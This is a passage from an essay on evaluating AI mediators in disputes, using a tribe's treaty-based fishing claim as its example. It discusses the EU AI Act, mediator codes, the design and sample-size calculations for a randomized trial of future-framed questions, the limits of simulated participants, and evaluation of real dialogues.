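Critics on the other side object to the aim of lowering hostility. They argue that the tribe's anger keeps the treaty on the agenda, because it brings people to meetings, helps raise money for lawyers and gets officials to return phone calls. If a mediator makes everyone friendlier but the river stays empty, the tribe has lost its best means of getting anything, to the farmers' benefit.

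Hruschka and Appel accept a version of this objection to their own chatbots. They point out that polarization can grow because a marginalized group is demanding equal rights, and that a depolarizing chatbot might then persuade people that the oppressors' views have value. They therefore limit their aim to disagreements within the range of productive democratic debate. This limit helps less than it seems to, because the two sides often disagree about whether their dispute falls within that range.

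The effects are small, which is somewhat reassuring. A chatbot that moves people a fraction of a point on a survey is unlikely to end a tribe's campaign for its treaty rights. But even a brief effect can do lasting harm if a delegate who feels friendly for a week signs an agreement that gives up twenty years of fishing.

Lower hostility is still valuable when people are threatening or attacking each other, because fewer injuries are a good result even if nothing has been settled. In other disputes, a mediator should report any fall in hostility alongside what has happened to the grievance. For the valley, that means reporting how much water reached the fish this summer, whether the government has acknowledged the violation, and what it has offered to do about it. If the thermometer ratings improve for a year and none of these changes, the critics are right about that mediator.

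### What codes and the law require

Mediators' codes of conduct already support most of the five checks. The American *Model Standards* of 2005 protect free and informed choice and forbid mediators to knowingly misrepresent a material fact. The *European Code of Conduct for Mediators*, from 2004, requires mediators to ensure parties understand the terms of an agreement and give informed consent to it. It also lets parties withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Neither code requires a mediator to explain the purpose of each question or to check on the parties a month later.

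The codes have little force against a software company. Mediators adopt the European one voluntarily, and the American one has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it. Both are also written for human mediators, who have a conscience and a reputation to lose. A company that offers an AI mediator could commit by contract to follow one of the codes, and parties would be wise to ask for that.

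The European Union's AI Act goes further. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" first among nine prohibited practices, and this ban took effect in February 2025. Under Article 5, the ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It applies whether the system is meant to distort people's decisions or merely has that effect.

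This rule would almost certainly allow a mediator to ask an ordinary question about 2056. It might prohibit using such questions to distract a delegate while she signs away her people's fishing rights. Much of what the five checks would catch falls between these cases, because influence can be hidden or unfair without causing harm that a court would call significant.

The Act also bans using AI to recognize emotions in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions. It defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as faces and voices. So an AI mediator in an office dispute generally may not monitor employees' voices for anger. Scoring the emotions in typed messages, as Hale and Gratch did, appears to fall outside the ban.

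Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers did not postpone it when they amended the Act that year. This requirement is weaker than the first check because a mediator can disclose that it is an AI and still conceal why it keeps asking about 2056.

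The Act's rules on dispute resolution are not yet in force. Annex III classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). The Act's preamble limits the uses in alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. An AI mediator that predicts how a judge would read the treaty, in talks that lead to a binding settlement, could well qualify as high-risk. One that only asks questions and summarizes the answers probably doesn't, though a regulator might disagree.

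High-risk systems will need risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay is partly because the technical standards companies would follow were not ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment postponed the problem without solving it. For at least another year, people in Europe who use an AI mediator will have to rely on the ban on harmful manipulation, the duty to disclose the AI, and whatever promises they can get from the company that runs it.

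## Designing a trial of future questions

No trial supports the claim that people settle disputes better when an AI asks about 2056, but a developer who makes that claim could run one. A computer would randomly assign groups of people in a dispute to different versions of the same AI mediator. Some would get a version that asks about 2056, and others would get an equally skilled version that keeps the parties' own question.

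### Twelve versions of one mediator

The trial varies three features at once, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. With the dam as the example, they are:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Time frame | Present: "Should the dam come out?" Near: "If the decision took effect in 5 years, should the dam come out?" Distant: the same question with 30 years. |
| Scenarios | None, or the group writes three short stories about how things could turn out. |
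| Role reversal | None, or each side restates the other's view until the other side accepts the summary. |

The comparison version asks the present question and uses neither scenarios nor role reversal. All twelve versions run on the same release of the same language model and have the same instructions about tone, when to step in and when to propose a trade. If only the future versions proposed trades, the effect of those proposals would look like an effect of the date. All sessions are the same length, so groups that write no stories spend the time others use for writing them on discussing the parties' own question.

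Groups with the present question write scenarios about the coming year, since a scenario has to describe some future. Every group, whichever question it discussed, finishes by settling terms that start next month, so that nobody can raise the score with promises for 30 years from now.

Small differences in the software can also mislead researchers. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a free chat window that gives people in every condition the same interface. By default, it reveals replies at 20 milliseconds per character. If the mediator's messages about the distant future were 500 characters longer than its messages in other conditions, people would wait ten more seconds for each one, and their impatience could be mistaken for an effect of the date they were asked about. Researchers can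 turn off the animation and limit the length of messages.

Participants have to really disagree, because people who are only acting have no dislike of the other side to lose. Li and colleagues wanted a supporter and an opponent in every group of three, but their volunteers leaned so heavily one way on public broadcasting that 53% of the groups on that topic had no opposing views. Researchers should therefore ask people about their views before inviting them to a mediation trial. Each side would have a two-to-one majority in half the groups. At least one dispute should involve an old wrong like the broken treaty, because a future question seems most likely to do damage in such cases.

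### What to measure, and what counts as harm

| Outcome | How to measure it | What would count as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gains | Points both sides win in the final terms | One side wins fewer points, even if the total rises |
| Issue polarization | Gap between the sides on the 0-to-100 scale | The gap grows |
| Affective polarization | Thermometer ratings of both sides, reported separately | Either side feels colder towards the other |
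| Discussion quality | Discourse Quality Index | People stop giving reasons, or stop mentioning the old wrong |
| Feeling heard | Private questionnaire, plus a rating of the other side's summary | One side feels less heard |
| Each side's movement | Change in position from before to after | One side gives way more only because the date is distant |
| Endorsement | Private question a month later: "Would you sign again?" | Fewer people on either side would sign |

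Joint gains should be the main outcome, because better trades are the most concrete benefit that supporters of future questions promise. Before the session, each person privately divides 100 points among the issues. Everyone must be able to add an issue, or the score will leave out the treaty. Researchers should also include groups that reach no deal, giving each side the points it would have if nothing changed. Otherwise, a mediator that settled only the easy disputes would look excellent.

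The total can hide an unfair deal. In the valley, trading water for fish passage brings the total to 150 points. The total is still 150 if the farmers also get their way on the whole timetable, but then they have 90 points and the tribe has 60. So the trial has to report each side's points as well.

Surveying people a month later shows whether they still endorse what they agreed to once they have calmed down. People who regret a deal may be less likely to answer, so the researchers should check whether their conclusion holds if they count everyone who doesn't answer as no longer endorsing the deal.

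The trial can measure both kinds of polarization by copying much of the questionnaire used by Kim and colleagues, who also asked where people thought each party stood and whether they would talk to the other side again.

Researchers should remove dates from the transcripts before scoring them on the Discourse Quality Index, because a grader who reads "2056" will know which version of the question the group discussed. The model that mediated the discussions should not grade them.

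The trial should use two measures of whether participants feel heard. The first should ask them about influence and pressure. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that most participants in the Habermas Machine experiments felt they had influenced the result, and that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people have also praised facilitators who changed very little. So for the second measure, each side in every version should write a short summary of the other's view at the end, and the other side should rate it.

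### How many people the trial needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. For an effect size *d*, the number of people in each arm (each condition being compared) is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula assumes that people answer independently, but people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers. For groups of three with a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.2.

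| Effect to detect | People per arm, if independent | People per arm, in groups of three | Groups per arm, if each group gets one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.31 (coaching before a discussion) | 163 | 196 | 163 (489 people) |
| *d* = 0.2 (a small effect) | 392 | 470 | 392 (1,176 people) |
| *d* = 0.08 (a later date on abstract thinking) | 2,450 | 2,940 | 2,450 (7,350 people) |

The last column is easy to overlook. Thermometer ratings come from individuals, but a group has only one joint score, so the formula counts groups for joint gains. The coaching trial's 0.31 was also a difference between groups' scores, so repeating that result would take 163 groups per arm, not 163 people.

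A sensible target effect for the trial is 0.2. The coaching effect is too optimistic a target because it came from a different technique. The best estimate of how much a later date affects abstract thinking is 0.08, and Calderon and colleagues put the plausible range at 0.003 to 0.16. A trial designed to find 0.2 would probably miss an effect that small, but this would matter little because an AI mediator can already propose trades without changing the question.

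With 392 groups for each of the three time frames, the trial needs 1,176 groups (3,528 people), or 98 groups for each of the twelve versions. About a fifth of Li and colleagues' recruits did not finish, so the researchers should recruit roughly 4,400 people. At Li and colleagues' rate of $20 an hour, paying the people who finish a 90-minute session would cost about $106,000.

The researchers also have to limit what they test. Seven outcomes and eleven comparisons with the original version make 77 tests, and about four would look significant by chance even if nothing worked. Before the first group meets, they should name joint gains as the main outcome and publish the few comparisons on which they will base their conclusions. They should analyse every group under the version it was assigned, even if it refused the question, because real parties will refuse too.

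### Why combinations need more people

Varying three features at once is efficient because every group helps to test each of them. For instance, 588 groups get scenarios and 588 don't. But comparing these groups only gives the average effect of scenarios across all the dates.

The techniques may work differently together than separately, which statisticians call an interaction. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), in which Republicans and Democrats argued with a chatbot, gives a possible example. Compared with writing an essay alone, arguing with the chatbot seemed to reduce polarization among people who defended their own side (*d* = 0.33), but it made almost no difference to people who argued against their side (*d* = 0.08). Overall, the experiment found no benefit from the chatbot. Neither group's result was statistically significant, so the apparent difference between them may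 also be due to chance.

To test whether role reversal helps more with a distant date than with the present question, the researchers have to estimate its effect in each case and subtract one estimate from the other. This difference is called an interaction. Each of the four averages used to calculate it comes from a quarter of the groups, so the result is twice as uncertain as a simple comparison, and matching that comparison's precision takes four times as many groups. A simple comparison at *d* = 0.2 takes 784 groups in total. An interaction of the same size takes 3,136, and one half as large takes 12,544. The trial described here would have only about a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2.

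It would be better to use the results for the combinations to decide what to test next. If one of the twelve versions looks much better than the rest, a second trial can compare just that version with the original question.

### Can simulated people take part instead?

A language model could simulate 3,528 people in an afternoon, and such simulations sometimes predict human results. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, including one on whether people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In group settings, the simulated and human effects went in the same direction in five of six comparisons.

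The most worrying evidence for a mediator comes from *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini soften ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet, by swapping emotive words for milder ones, such as "criticism" for "attack". The change made no detectable difference to how 176 Republicans rated the headlines. But when o3-mini simulated 176 Republicans with matching profiles, the simulated readers rated the softened headlines as less biased, more trustworthy and more complete. Simulations with five other models produced the same error.

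A second experiment reframed the headlines more thoroughly, and this time real conservatives' ratings of bias fell by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, while simulated conservatives' ratings fell by 0.96. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly, which didn't happen. An AI mediator that tested its questions on simulated farmers could easily be just as overconfident about their effects.

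Simulated groups can also be too agreeable. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) based one simulation on a classic experiment about group polarization, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leans. Four simulated people started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3 and talked until they agreed. On average their opinions barely moved (−0.09), and most ended near the middle of the group. When told to say what they really thought, they talked two and a half times as much but didn't become more extreme. Any mediator would look effective in a trial with simulated people like these, because they compromise even without a mediator.

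Other studies also give reasons for caution about simulating participants. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), when people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated belief changes matched human ones only when the models started from realistic opinions.

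Even a match between simulated and human results can mean little. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. In 58 of them, the prediction was close enough to the human result to pass a standard test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. But always predicting "no effect" would have passed in 42 of those 58. If a distant date improves deals by only 0.08, a simulation in which dates have no effect will look accurate.

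Simulated people are still useful for testing the mediator before the trial. They can show whether it sticks to its assigned question, writes too much or stops following a rule after an hour, and they can help researchers drop a clearly bad wording. Researchers need real people to find out how large the benefit is and whether the tribe is losing out.

### Evaluating a real dispute

A trial with strangers leaves out much of what matters in the valley, such as mortgages and a treaty. Evaluators of real dialogues usually have no comparison group and have developed other methods. *Guide for Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogues* (Krasovska and Kyselova, 2026) sets out a procedure for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a draft of which was tried on five dialogues in Ukraine.

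They separate three kinds of results. The quality of the process covers everything up to the last meeting. Initial results are what participants achieved, and how their attitudes and behaviour changed, up to two or three months later. For long-term results, evaluators check at least six months after the last meeting whether the changes have lasted and whether they have spread to institutions or to people who weren't there.

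At the last meeting, participants fill in an anonymous questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether they felt pressure from anyone and whether the facilitators were impartial. The facilitators answer matching questions, and the evaluator looks into any differences. The evaluator then interviews at least two people from each group to find evidence for the changes they reported. Some questions are open, such as what has changed in a person's life since the dialogue, because important results are often unplanned.

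This procedure needs two changes for an AI mediator. A human observer should fill in the facilitator's form, since models seem to overrate their own work. Krasovska and Kyselova note that confidentiality rules out transcripts in most dialogues. A chat program produces one automatically, so the parties should also agree beforehand on strict rules for who can read it and when it will be deleted.

The weak point of such evaluations is showing that the dialogue caused the results. The guide suggests asking people whether they could have solved the problem without it, but they can only guess. A pilot in the valley would have the same weakness, though it could still measure a good deal:

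- how often each side refuses the question about the future
- whether the talks return to the treaty afterwards
- whether people can say what they gave up
- how many would sign again after one month and after six
- how much water has reached the fish

A trial could also suggest whether asking about the future leads to better offers. The mediator would start with the original question and record each side's best offer, then ask about 2056 and record the offers again. If the farmers now offer more water, the new question may have helped, but another hour of talking might have done the same. The evidence would be stronger if several valleys switched questions in different weeks and offers improved just after each switch.

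A pilot is better at revealing harm than at proving benefit, because people in one valley who are content afterward might have been content anyway. But if a delegate says she signed because the mediator kept asking, that is reason enough to stop and investigate.

### A rule fixed in advance

The researchers should publish their decision rule with the design, before they have any results to defend. The rule below applies separately to each date, to scenarios and to role reversal. It sets 0.2 as both the smallest benefit worth having and the largest loss worth risking. If 70% of people would normally sign again, a loss of 0.2 in endorsement means a drop of about nine percentage points.

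| Decision | Results that justify it |
|---|---|
| Use | Joint gains rise by at least 0.2, and the 95% interval is entirely above zero. For every harm in the list, the 90% interval rules out a loss of 0.2 or more on either side. A second trial, run by other researchers, agrees. |
| Restricted use | The technique passes the same tests, but only in a kind of dispute that the researchers named beforehand, such as disputes without an unacknowledged wrong. Or it improves feelings or discussion but not deals, and passes every test for harm. The mediator may then offer it for that purpose, after explaining why, and anyone may refuse. |
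| No use | Anything else, including results too uncertain to tell. |

Before the trial starts, each version also has to pass the neutrality audit and the checks for manipulation. The tests for harm are demanding but passable. The developer has to show that serious harm is unlikely, not just fail to find any. If a question does no harm, a trial with 392 groups per arm has about an 88% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.2 in one side's points.

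Suppose the 30-year question raises joint gains by 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.39, but the tribe's points fall by 0.15, with a 90% interval from −0.27 to −0.03. The tribe's loss could be larger than 0.2, so under the rule the mediator keeps the original question, even though the two sides together won more points with the 30-year question.
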